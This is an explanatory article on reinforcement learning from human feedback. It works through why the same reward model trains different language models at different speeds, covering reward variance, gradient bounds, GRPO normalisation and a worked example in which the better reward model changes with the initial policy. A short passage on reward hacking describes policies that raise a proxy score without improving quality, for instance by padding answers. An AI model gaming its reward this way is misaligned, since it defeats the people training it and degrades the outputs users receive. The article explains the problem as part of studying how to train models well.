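# Why the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly

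## How a reward model trains a language model, and how reward models are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models towards qualities that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any output a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. Developers can train their own reward model or download a public one, and several leaderboards rank the public ones.

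Suppose two teams download the reward model at the top of a leaderboard. They use the same training code, prompts, and number of steps, and differ only in the language model they start from. One team's model improves quickly, while the other's barely improves. Neither team could have predicted this from the leaderboard, because it lists a single score for each reward model, regardless of which language model it will be used to train.

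The two teams are invented, but researchers have met the problem in practice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) present one such leaderboard in *RewardBench 2* and warn against simply taking its top entry for RLHF. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace much of the difference to reward variance, or how widely a reward model's scores spread over a particular language model's outputs. Understanding why that spread should matter requires knowing how the training works and what the leaderboards measure.

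### The three steps of RLHF

After pretraining, a language model tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining. In the early recipe that OpenAI's InstructGPT established in 2022, about 10,000 examples were enough.

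The fine-tuned model is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. For each prompt $x$, it gives every possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Nearly all of these probabilities are negligible. Two policies with different pretraining or different fine-tuning data will put their probability on different outputs, even if a casual user would find the two models about equally good.

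The next step produces the reward model. For each prompt, annotators look at two outputs and pick one, which gives a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$. (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this.) The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons, and which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

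$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

If both outputs get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen output scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of chosen and rejected outputs apart. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The loss is computed only on outputs in the preference dataset. If a policy writes in a way that the dataset hardly covers, the loss doesn't directly determine how far apart the reward model's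 scores for that policy's outputs will be.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the policy. Razin and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of training prompts and $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model. The first term inside the brackets is the average score of the outputs that the policy produces. An output that the policy almost never produces contributes almost nothing to this average, unless its score is enormous. The second term subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the current policy has moved from the initial policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and is zero when the two are identical. A large coefficient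 $\lambda$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which preserves the abilities it acquired in pretraining and fine-tuning. A small $\lambda$ lets the policy move further from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to increase the score.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible outputs, so the algorithms estimate it from samples. They draw a prompt, have the policy generate one or more outputs, and use the reward model to score each finished output once. From each score they subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual score on that prompt, to get the advantage. A policy-gradient step then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

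Three such algorithms are common in the literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, uses that prediction as the baseline, and limits how far a single update can move the policy. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several outputs per prompt and compares each score with the average of the others, so it needs no additional network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of outputs per prompt, but it subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates.

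Suppose the policy produces four outputs for one prompt and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1 and 0. RLOO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the average score of the other three from its own score. The top output's advantage is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, the bottom output's is 0 − 4/3 = −4/3, and each middle output's is 1 − 1 = 0. The update therefore raises the probability of the best output and lowers that of the worst, while the middle two contribute nothing to it.

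### The score and the thing it stands for

The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the ground-truth reward, which the developer wants to raise. The ground-truth reward is the quality of the outputs by whatever standard the annotators' choices reflect, and the theory treats it as an unknown function $r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)$. In a real project, checking it means asking people, which is slow and expensive.

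Researchers mostly simulate human judgment by treating a large, strong reward model as the ground truth. They use it to label the preference data, train smaller reward models on those labels, and then score the finished policy with the strong model again. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits this set-up to Gao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 to study what happens when a policy is optimized too far against a proxy reward model. The set-up makes experiments cheap and repeatable. However, in most of this literature, "the policy improved" means only that its outputs got higher scores from the stronger reward model, so any quirk in that model's scoring can be mistaken for quality.

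Training optimizes the proxy reward, so when the proxy differs from the ground truth, the policy can learn to raise its score without improving quality. This is called reward hacking. If training goes on long enough, the ground-truth reward can start to fall while the proxy reward still climbs. Length is a familiar example. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the length of an output and its reward. A policy trained with a reward model that has this bias can raise its score by padding its answers. Protections against reward hacking include the KL penalty and stopping training early. Early stopping matters more for what follows.

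### Accuracy and the leaderboards

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy: the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $D$ over pairs of outputs, Razin and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,D}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

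The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 otherwise, so accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.9 and a bad one 0.1 is as accurate on that pair as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50.

Accuracy is defined only once a distribution $D$ is chosen. During RLHF the reward model scores on-policy outputs, which are sampled from the policy being trained. Everything else is off-policy, including answers by other models, by people, or by the same model at another stage. The same reward model's accuracy can differ considerably between the two. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found that it ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. On pairs sampled from the policy they were about to train, a fine-tuned version of the small open model Pythia-2.8B,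 it ranked 58.7% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A reward-model benchmark uses the same fixed $D$ for everyone. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced as the first such benchmark, consists of trios of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. The reward model scores the two outputs separately and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher. Other language models wrote most of the outputs, long before anyone ran the benchmark. One set of chat trios pairs answers by GPT-4 Turbo with answers by Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The coding trios pair correct programs with buggy ones. Such pairs are used because one can check why the better output is better. Older test sets rely only on annotators' preferences, and because annotators disagree with one another, accuracy on these sets tops out between 60 and 70%.

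The benchmark then boils the wins down to one number. Four sections (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) count fully, and a fifth, made up of older preference datasets, counts half. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the leading open model when the paper appeared, scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the four main sections and 74.3 on the older datasets, which works out at 89.0 overall. More than 80 reward models went through the same procedure, and the leaderboard sorts them by that overall figure. (The same ArmoRM later served Razin and colleagues as the ground truth in their main experiments.)

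RewardBench 2, the successor, is harder but works on the same principle. It has 1,865 prompts, with outputs from 20 models and some by human writers. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to score the one right output above three wrong ones, so guessing yields 25%. The top entry in Malik and colleagues' published table averaged 84.1.

Benchmarks are attractive because scoring a few thousand ready-made texts takes far less computation than a reinforcement-learning run for each candidate reward model. They also produce a single public ranking that does not depend on the policy being trained. But the benchmark's outputs are off-policy for almost every policy that a leaderboard reader might want to train. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy measured this way may mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

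### Choosing outputs without training

A reward model can also be useful when the language model isn't being trained. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy generates $N$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

For best-of-N, accuracy is nearly all that matters. The procedure uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. If every gap between scores shrank to a tenth of its size, best-of-N would still return the same output. In RLOO, the same change would shrink every advantage to a tenth, which would also shrink the reward's contribution to the update. A developer can correct for a uniform change by rescaling the scores, and careful experimenters do. But rescaling doesn't help if the gaps are wide on some outputs and tiny on the ones the policy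 produces.

### Teaching quality

A reward model that trains a policy needs a measure of its own, and the natural one is speed. Let $\pi_{\theta(t)}$ be the policy after training for a time $t$, and pick an amount $\gamma$ of ground-truth reward that one would like to gain. Razin and colleagues study the time

$$t_\gamma = \min\Big\{t : \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(t)}}[r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r_{\mathrm{G}}(x,y)] + \gamma\Big\}$$

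The shorter this time, the better the reward model's teaching quality for that initial policy. Training maximises $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$, but the time depends on how fast $r_{\mathrm{G}}$ rises. A reward model can therefore do badly because its scores hardly change the policy, or because they change it quickly in a direction that has little to do with quality. Experiments usually fix the amount of training instead and compare how much ground-truth reward the policy gains with each reward model.

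Training speed matters partly because training is expensive. Every update needs new outputs from the policy and new scores from the reward model, and Lambert describes RLHF as far more costly than fine-tuning on examples. As an example of the compute that reinforcement learning on a language model can require, he cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open reasoning model whose reinforcement-learning stage used 200 GPUs for four weeks. That stage was reasoning training, not RLHF in the narrow sense, but the work of generating and scoring outputs is much the same.

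Reward hacking also limits how long training can usefully run. The ground-truth reward can start to fall when training on an imperfect proxy goes on too long, so developers commonly stop after a few passes over the prompts. Razin and colleagues made six in their main experiments. A highly accurate reward model is of little use to a team that stops at six passes if its benefits appear only after sixty. The stopping point can even determine which reward model performs better, because one that produces fast early gains may level off while a slower one is still producing gains.

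The definition also fixes the initial policy. A different initial policy can have a different $t_\gamma$ even with the same reward model, prompts and algorithm. This is the situation of the two teams that downloaded the same reward model.

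## Why reward variance belongs to a reward model and a policy together

A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own outputs. Four outputs with equal scores all get an advantage of zero, however good or bad they are, and the update changes nothing. Reward variance measures how large the differences typically are. For a prompt $x$, a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a reward model $r$, Razin and colleagues define it as

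$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)^2\Big], \qquad \bar r = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y')]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. An equivalent form uses pairs of outputs:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

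Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the reward model's scores for two outputs sampled independently from the policy. Training does something similar, since the algorithm samples a few outputs and compares their scores. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

Both forms take the average over the policy's own distribution, so a reward model has no reward variance by itself. Someone who knew its score for every possible text would still need to know how often the policy writes each text to calculate the variance.

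(Reinforcement-learning papers more often discuss the variance of gradient estimates. That is a measure of sampling noise, and lower is better. Reward variance is a different quantity.)

### One reward model and two policies

Suppose a prompt has only four possible outputs. One reward model scores them, and two policies, P and Q, produce them with different probabilities.

| Output | Reward | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
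|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| b | 0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

Both policies have an average reward of 0.5. Outputs c and d score 0.5, so only a and b contribute to the variance, each with a squared distance of 0.25 from the average. For P the variance is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. For Q it is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which is 40 times smaller.

Two outputs from P have different scores 64% of the time, and two outputs from Q only 4% of the time. Razin and colleagues sampled two outputs per prompt in their RLOO runs, so the reward would contribute nothing to the update on this prompt in 36% of draws for P and 96% of draws for Q, because their scores would be equal. A benchmark that compares a with b would record the same correct ranking in either case.

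### From variance to the gradient

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable number, a logit $\theta_y$, for each possible output. Razin and colleagues call this a tabular policy. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{y'}}$, so raising one logit makes that output more likely and every other output less likely:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y')\big(\mathbf{1}[y'=y]-\pi(y)\big)$$

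The average reward is $\bar r = \sum_{y'}\pi(y')r(y')$. Differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,r(y')\big(\mathbf{1}[y'=y]-\pi(y)\big) = \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

Each component of the gradient is an output's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average, so it is close to zero if either factor is. For P, the components are 0.2 for a, −0.2 for b, and zero for c and d. For Q, they are 0.005 for a, −0.005 for b, and zero for c and d. Q's gradient is small because Q rarely produces a or b, and the outputs it usually produces, c and d, have average scores.

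The standard deviation of the rewards, which is the square root of the variance, limits the length of this gradient. The absolute values of the components add up to the average distance from the mean. Jensen's inequality implies that an average distance can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance. The length of a vector, in turn, can't exceed the sum of its absolute components. Therefore

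$$\|\nabla \bar r\| \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,|r(y)-\bar r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]}$$

For P the three quantities are 0.28, 0.40 and 0.45, and for Q they are 0.007, 0.01 and 0.07.

If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the average reward initially rises at a rate equal to the gradient's squared length. This rate is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 for P and 0.005² + 0.005² = 0.00005 for Q. P's average reward therefore starts rising 1,600 times faster than Q's, although its variance is only 40 times larger. The formula for the rate, $\sum_y \pi(y)^2(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, squares each probability, so the rarity of a and b under Q lowers the rate more than it lowers the variance. The KL penalty doesn't affect these initial rates, because the policy starts out identical to its reference, where the penalty's gradient is zero.

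### The bound for real language models

A real language model doesn't have a separate logit for each output. It writes token by token, and the same parameters determine the probabilities of every token. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for this case. With rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \bar r(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,J\cdot \mathrm{SD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]^{2/3}$$

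where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens and $J$ measures how strongly the next-token logits can respond to a small change in the parameters.

The power of 2/3 comes from splitting the outputs into two sets by how far their scores lie from the average. Outputs whose scores lie within a threshold $c$ of the average contribute at most $2LJc$ to the gradient. Outputs further away can have larger effects, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4LJ\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ makes the two bounds add up to $6LJ\,\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, and the cube root of the variance is the standard deviation to the power 2/3.

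The bound holds whatever the average reward is, so a policy whose outputs are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose outputs are all equally good. The 2024 paper proves a similar result for PPO. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the target answers come from outside the policy.

Most training runs use Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients, but Adam does not compensate for the small gradient of a prompt with low reward variance. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so that prompt still contributes little next to the others.

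The 2024 paper also tested the effect by using PPO and Adam to train GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by current standards, on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a reward standard deviation near zero even though their average reward was low. One was ToTTo, in which the model has to describe a table in a sentence. The pretrained model often continued the text of the prompt instead, so nearly all its outputs earned the same poor score. Across ToTTo prompts, the initial reward standard deviation had a correlation of 0.46 with how much reinforcement learning changed the average reward, compared with 0.16 for supervised fine-tuning.

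The most promising remedy that Razin and colleagues found in that paper was to change the policy with a short phase of supervised fine-tuning. This left fewer prompts with low reward variance, although the reward function and the prompts stayed the same. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the samples reached 96% of the reward that it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied outputs were not adequate substitutes.

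### How long training must take

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow. A ball near the top of a smooth hill is on almost level ground, but it can soon roll onto a steep slope. How fast the gradient changes depends on the second derivative of the objective, how fast the second derivative changes depends on the third, and so on. If these higher derivatives stayed large while the gradient was tiny, the policy could leave the flat region almost at once.

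Razin and colleagues rule this out in the 2025 paper by showing that low variance also limits its own growth. Let $v(t)$ be the average reward variance over the training prompts at time $t$, with the KL penalty included in the reward. Two things determine how fast $v$ can grow. One is the speed at which the parameters move, which is at most $12LJv^{1/3}$ by a version of the gradient bound. The other is the effect of a parameter change on the variance. A parameter change alters the variance by making some outputs more likely and others less likely, and this effect is at most $2LJv$. (The penalty adds one more term, which can only reduce the growth.) Multiplying the two gives

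$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le 24L^2J^2\,v^{4/3} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad v(t) \le \frac{v(0)}{\big(1-8L^2J^2\,v(0)^{1/3}\,t\big)^3}$$

The denominator stays close to 1 until $t$ becomes a sizeable fraction of $1/(8L^2J^2v(0)^{1/3})$. Until then the variance stays low, the gradient stays small, and the parameters barely move. The time needed to raise the expected reward by $\gamma$ therefore satisfies

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

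The second term in the minimum, which depends on the penalty coefficient $\lambda$, equals 1 when there is no KL penalty. The bound applies to the ground-truth reward as well as the proxy reward, because a policy whose parameters barely move can't improve much on any reward. It also applies however accurate the reward model is.

With a power of −1/3, a variance 1,000 times lower makes the minimum time 10 times longer, and the minimum for Q is 3.4 times longer than for P. The version for tabular policies has a power of −1/2, which makes the minimum for Q 6.3 times longer. Both figures are far below the 1,600-fold difference in initial speed, so the bound is loose. It also can't be used to predict the number of training steps, because with outputs of up to 512 tokens, $8L^2$ is over two million, and dividing by it makes the guaranteed minimum very small. The bound is useful for showing that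 lower variance raises the minimum time and that this minimum depends on the initial policy.

The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates gradients from samples. It also takes $J$ as the largest value over the whole run, so a network whose outputs became much more sensitive to its parameters during training could in theory escape the slowdown. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely in practice, because reward variance correlated strongly with the increase in reward in their experiments.

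### High variance does not guarantee speed

The theorem sets a minimum training time but no maximum. Suppose a tabular policy has a million equally likely outputs, and half of them score 1 while the other half score 0. The variance is 0.25, the highest possible for scores between 0 and 1. Yet the average reward initially rises at a rate of only 0.00000025, because each output has its own logit and the gradient can barely change any one of them. Real language models share parameters between outputs, so learning that one answer is good usually helps with similar answers. How much it helps depends on the network, and the variance doesn't measure this.

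High variance can also speed up learning in the wrong direction. Swapping the scores of a and b in the four-output example leaves P's variance at 0.2, and the proxy reward still rises at a rate of 0.08, but training now makes the worst output more likely and the best one less likely.

### Pass/fail rewards

For mathematics and coding, developers often replace the learned reward model with an automatic checker that gives 1 to a correct output and 0 to a wrong one. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, its average reward is $p$ and its reward variance is

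$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Take a checker that never makes a mistake. For a policy that solves a problem half the time, the variance is 0.25. For a policy that solves it 2% of the time, the variance is about 0.02. The checker's accuracy is 100% in both cases. (A policy that succeeds 98% of the time also has a variance of about 0.02, but it has little left to learn.)

When a single logit determines the success rate $p$, the gradient equals the reward variance, and $p$ rises at a rate of $p^2(1-p)^2$. Going from 50% to 60% then takes 1.6 units of time, while going from 2% to 12% takes 46 units, about 28 times as long. The policy that starts at 50% initially improves 163 times as fast as the one that starts at 2%, but the gap in speed narrows because the weaker policy's variance grows as it improves.

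### The units of reward variance

Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. A checker that awards 10 points instead of 1 produces 100 times the variance but provides no new information. The gradient becomes ten times larger, and so does the error from estimating it with a few samples. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying rewards in preliminary experiments, and the trends did not change.

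Variances of different reward models are comparable only after they share a scale. Razin and colleagues took 500 training prompts and sampled 10 outputs for each from the initial policy. For each reward model they computed the mean and standard deviation of all 5,000 scores together, then subtracted the mean from every score and divided by the standard deviation. The law of total variance splits the variation in such a pool into two parts:

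$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]\big)$$

The first part, the average reward variance, comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt, and the second part comes from differences between prompts. Since the division makes the total equal to 1, an average reward variance of 0.6 means that 60% of the variation is within prompts.

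The within-prompt share of reward variance can be low for two reasons. The reward model may give similar scores to all of the policy's outputs for a prompt, or its average score may differ a lot from one prompt to the next. If it adds ten points to every answer about coding, for example, neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the advantages change, but the pooled standard deviation increases, and dividing by it shrinks the score gaps within each prompt.

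Razin and colleagues repeated one experiment, on a Pythia model with a billion parameters, but divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance. The variances calculated with the original scaling still tracked how fast the reward rose. This supports their measure but complicates the explanation, because the new scaling sets every reward model's average variance to 1 at the start of training, so differences in that average can't explain differences in speed.

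How the variance is spread over prompts may explain part of the difference in training speed. One of the paper's reward models ranks outputs perfectly, but its scores are 1,000 times smaller on half of the training prompts. Multiplying all its scores by the same number can raise the average variance to any level, but the policy would still learn almost entirely from the prompts with larger scores.

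### Does GRPO remove the effect?

GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which removes the effect of the scores' scale. For scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, and they would be the same if every gap between scores were a hundred times smaller. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the general rule: unless all scores in a group are equal, the squared advantages add up to $G-1$, where $G$ is the group size. If the algorithm divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, each group's sum of squared advantages would be proportional to its share of the reward variance. The lower bound on training time assumes training without GRPO's division, so we can't use it to determine whether reward variance still matters under GRPO.

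The objection is partly right, because scores from a learned reward model rarely tie exactly and GRPO turns even tiny gaps into full-sized updates. In *Many Right Answers*, when seven of eight outputs have the same score and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, regardless of the size of the gap. If the gap is no larger than the error in the scores, chance determines which output gets the large advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per prompt, the advantages depend only on the sign of the gap. Under GRPO, low reward variance can therefore make updates unreliable, even though it no longer makes them small.

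*Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, describes another drawback. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards differ only slightly. This evens out the updates when there is a single goal, such as a correct answer, but it can distort training when reward sizes reflect priorities among several goals.

The division also can't make rare outputs common. In the four-output example, with groups large enough to remove sampling noise, the division multiplies P's update by 2.2 and Q's by 14. The initial rates of reward gain become 0.18 and 0.0007, so P still learns about 250 times faster, compared with 1,600 times without the division. Real groups are much smaller. With eight outputs per group, 85% of Q's groups contain only c and d. All the scores in such a group are equal, so the standard deviation is zero, and standard implementations set every advantage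 to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains.

Bay and Yearick work out the pass/fail case exactly in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). If $k$ of $G$ outputs are correct, the group's standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct output gets an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one gets $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaged over the group, the update is

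$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct outputs, and $\bar s_-$ is the same average over the wrong ones. The update still shrinks with the standard deviation. Without the division it would be $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$, so GRPO replaces a dependence on the variance with a weaker dependence on its square root.

Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division shrinks advantages by nearly a factor of three for groups of 8, and by up to a factor of ten for groups of 64 to 128.

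For a policy with a single logit per prompt and groups of eight, these formulas give the following averages:

| Success rate | Reward variance | Groups with all scores equal | Average update without division | Average update with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 85% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the update at a 50% success rate is about 13 times as large as at 2%. With the division and groups of eight, it is still about 9 times as large, because at 2% most groups contain no correct output. Extremely large groups would reduce the ratio to 3.6.

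Such groups are common on real problems. The probability that all $G$ outputs get the same mark is $p^G+(1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of 8, 44% of problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% would give none. In 64 attempts at each problem, the model always succeeded or always failed on 11.2% of them. These figures describe a fixed model, and the share that gives no signal changes as a policy learns. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% at the worst point of training.

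*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 problems on which a small Qwen model got the same score in all 512 attempts. On these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that even groups that give a signal, those with mixed results, overstate a policy's success rate on problems it usually fails. At a true rate of 2%, groups of eight with at least one success have an average success rate of about 13%. This makes the baseline too high, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales the error without removing it.

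Several methods try to avoid the wasted groups. DAPO discards them and samples others until the batch is full. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two alternatives: GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which gave each of 6,000 prompts a single logit, DAPO raised success on the hardest quarter of prompts fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

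Creating variance artificially is less promising. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses adding made-up outputs with zero reward to a group whose real outputs are all correct. Adding more of them increases the advantage of each correct output, but the paper concludes that a larger advantage doesn't improve performance.

Most of this work on GRPO concerns pass/fail checkers, and there is less direct evidence for learned reward models. However, Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO in one set of runs with several policies, and they report that the implications of their theory hold there too.

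## A proof that the better reward model can change with the initial policy

A reward model that trains P quickly and Q slowly may still be the best one for both policies, so a leaderboard could rank it correctly for both. A single ranking fails only when a second reward model is worse than the first for P and better for Q. Razin and colleagues prove that such reversals exist, and adding a second reward model to the four-output example produces one.

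### Two reward models and two policies

The reward model in that example, which we can call the ab model, separates a from b and gives c and d the same score. The new one, the cd model, separates c from d and gives a and b the same score. Suppose that a and c are good outputs and that b and d are bad.

| Output | Ground truth | ab model | cd model | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
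| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| d | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

The four outputs form six pairs. In four of them, one output is truly better. Each reward model ranks three of these correctly and gives equal scores in the fourth. In the other two pairs, the outputs are equally good, but each reward model gives them different scores. Each model therefore has an accuracy of 3 out of 6, so both would get the same score on a benchmark made of all the pairs. Both policies also start with the same average ground-truth reward, 0.5.

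Training moves the logits along the gradient of the proxy reward. The ground-truth reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient and the proxy's:

$$\frac{d\bar r_{\mathrm{G}}}{dt} = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(y)-\bar r_{\mathrm{RM}}\big)\big(r_{\mathrm{G}}(y)-\bar r_{\mathrm{G}}\big)$$

An output adds to the rate when its reward is above average under both the reward model and the ground truth, or below average under both. Under P and the ab model, a contributes 0.4² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04, b contributes the same, and c and d contribute nothing, so the rate is 0.08. The same calculation gives the rates for the other three combinations. The last column below comes from solving the training equations numerically.

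| Policy | Reward model | Reward variance | Initial rate of ground-truth gain | Time to raise the ground truth from 0.5 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ab | 0.2 | 0.08 | 3.8 |
| P | cd | 0.05 | 0.005 | 20 |
| Q | ab | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 170 |
| Q | cd | 0.245 | 0.12 | 2.5 |

At the start, P improves 16 times as fast with the ab model as with the cd model, while Q improves 2,400 times as fast with the cd model as with the ab model. The differences in total time are smaller, about 5-fold for P and 70-fold for Q, because a slow run speeds up once its rare outputs become more common. The model that is faster at the start still takes less time overall, so the ab model is the better choice for training P and the cd model is better for Q.

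The choice of reward model affects how quickly each policy improves, but not the ground-truth reward it eventually reaches. The ab model gives its highest score to a, and the cd model gives its highest score to c. Both outputs are good, so training either policy with either reward model would eventually raise its ground-truth reward to 1.

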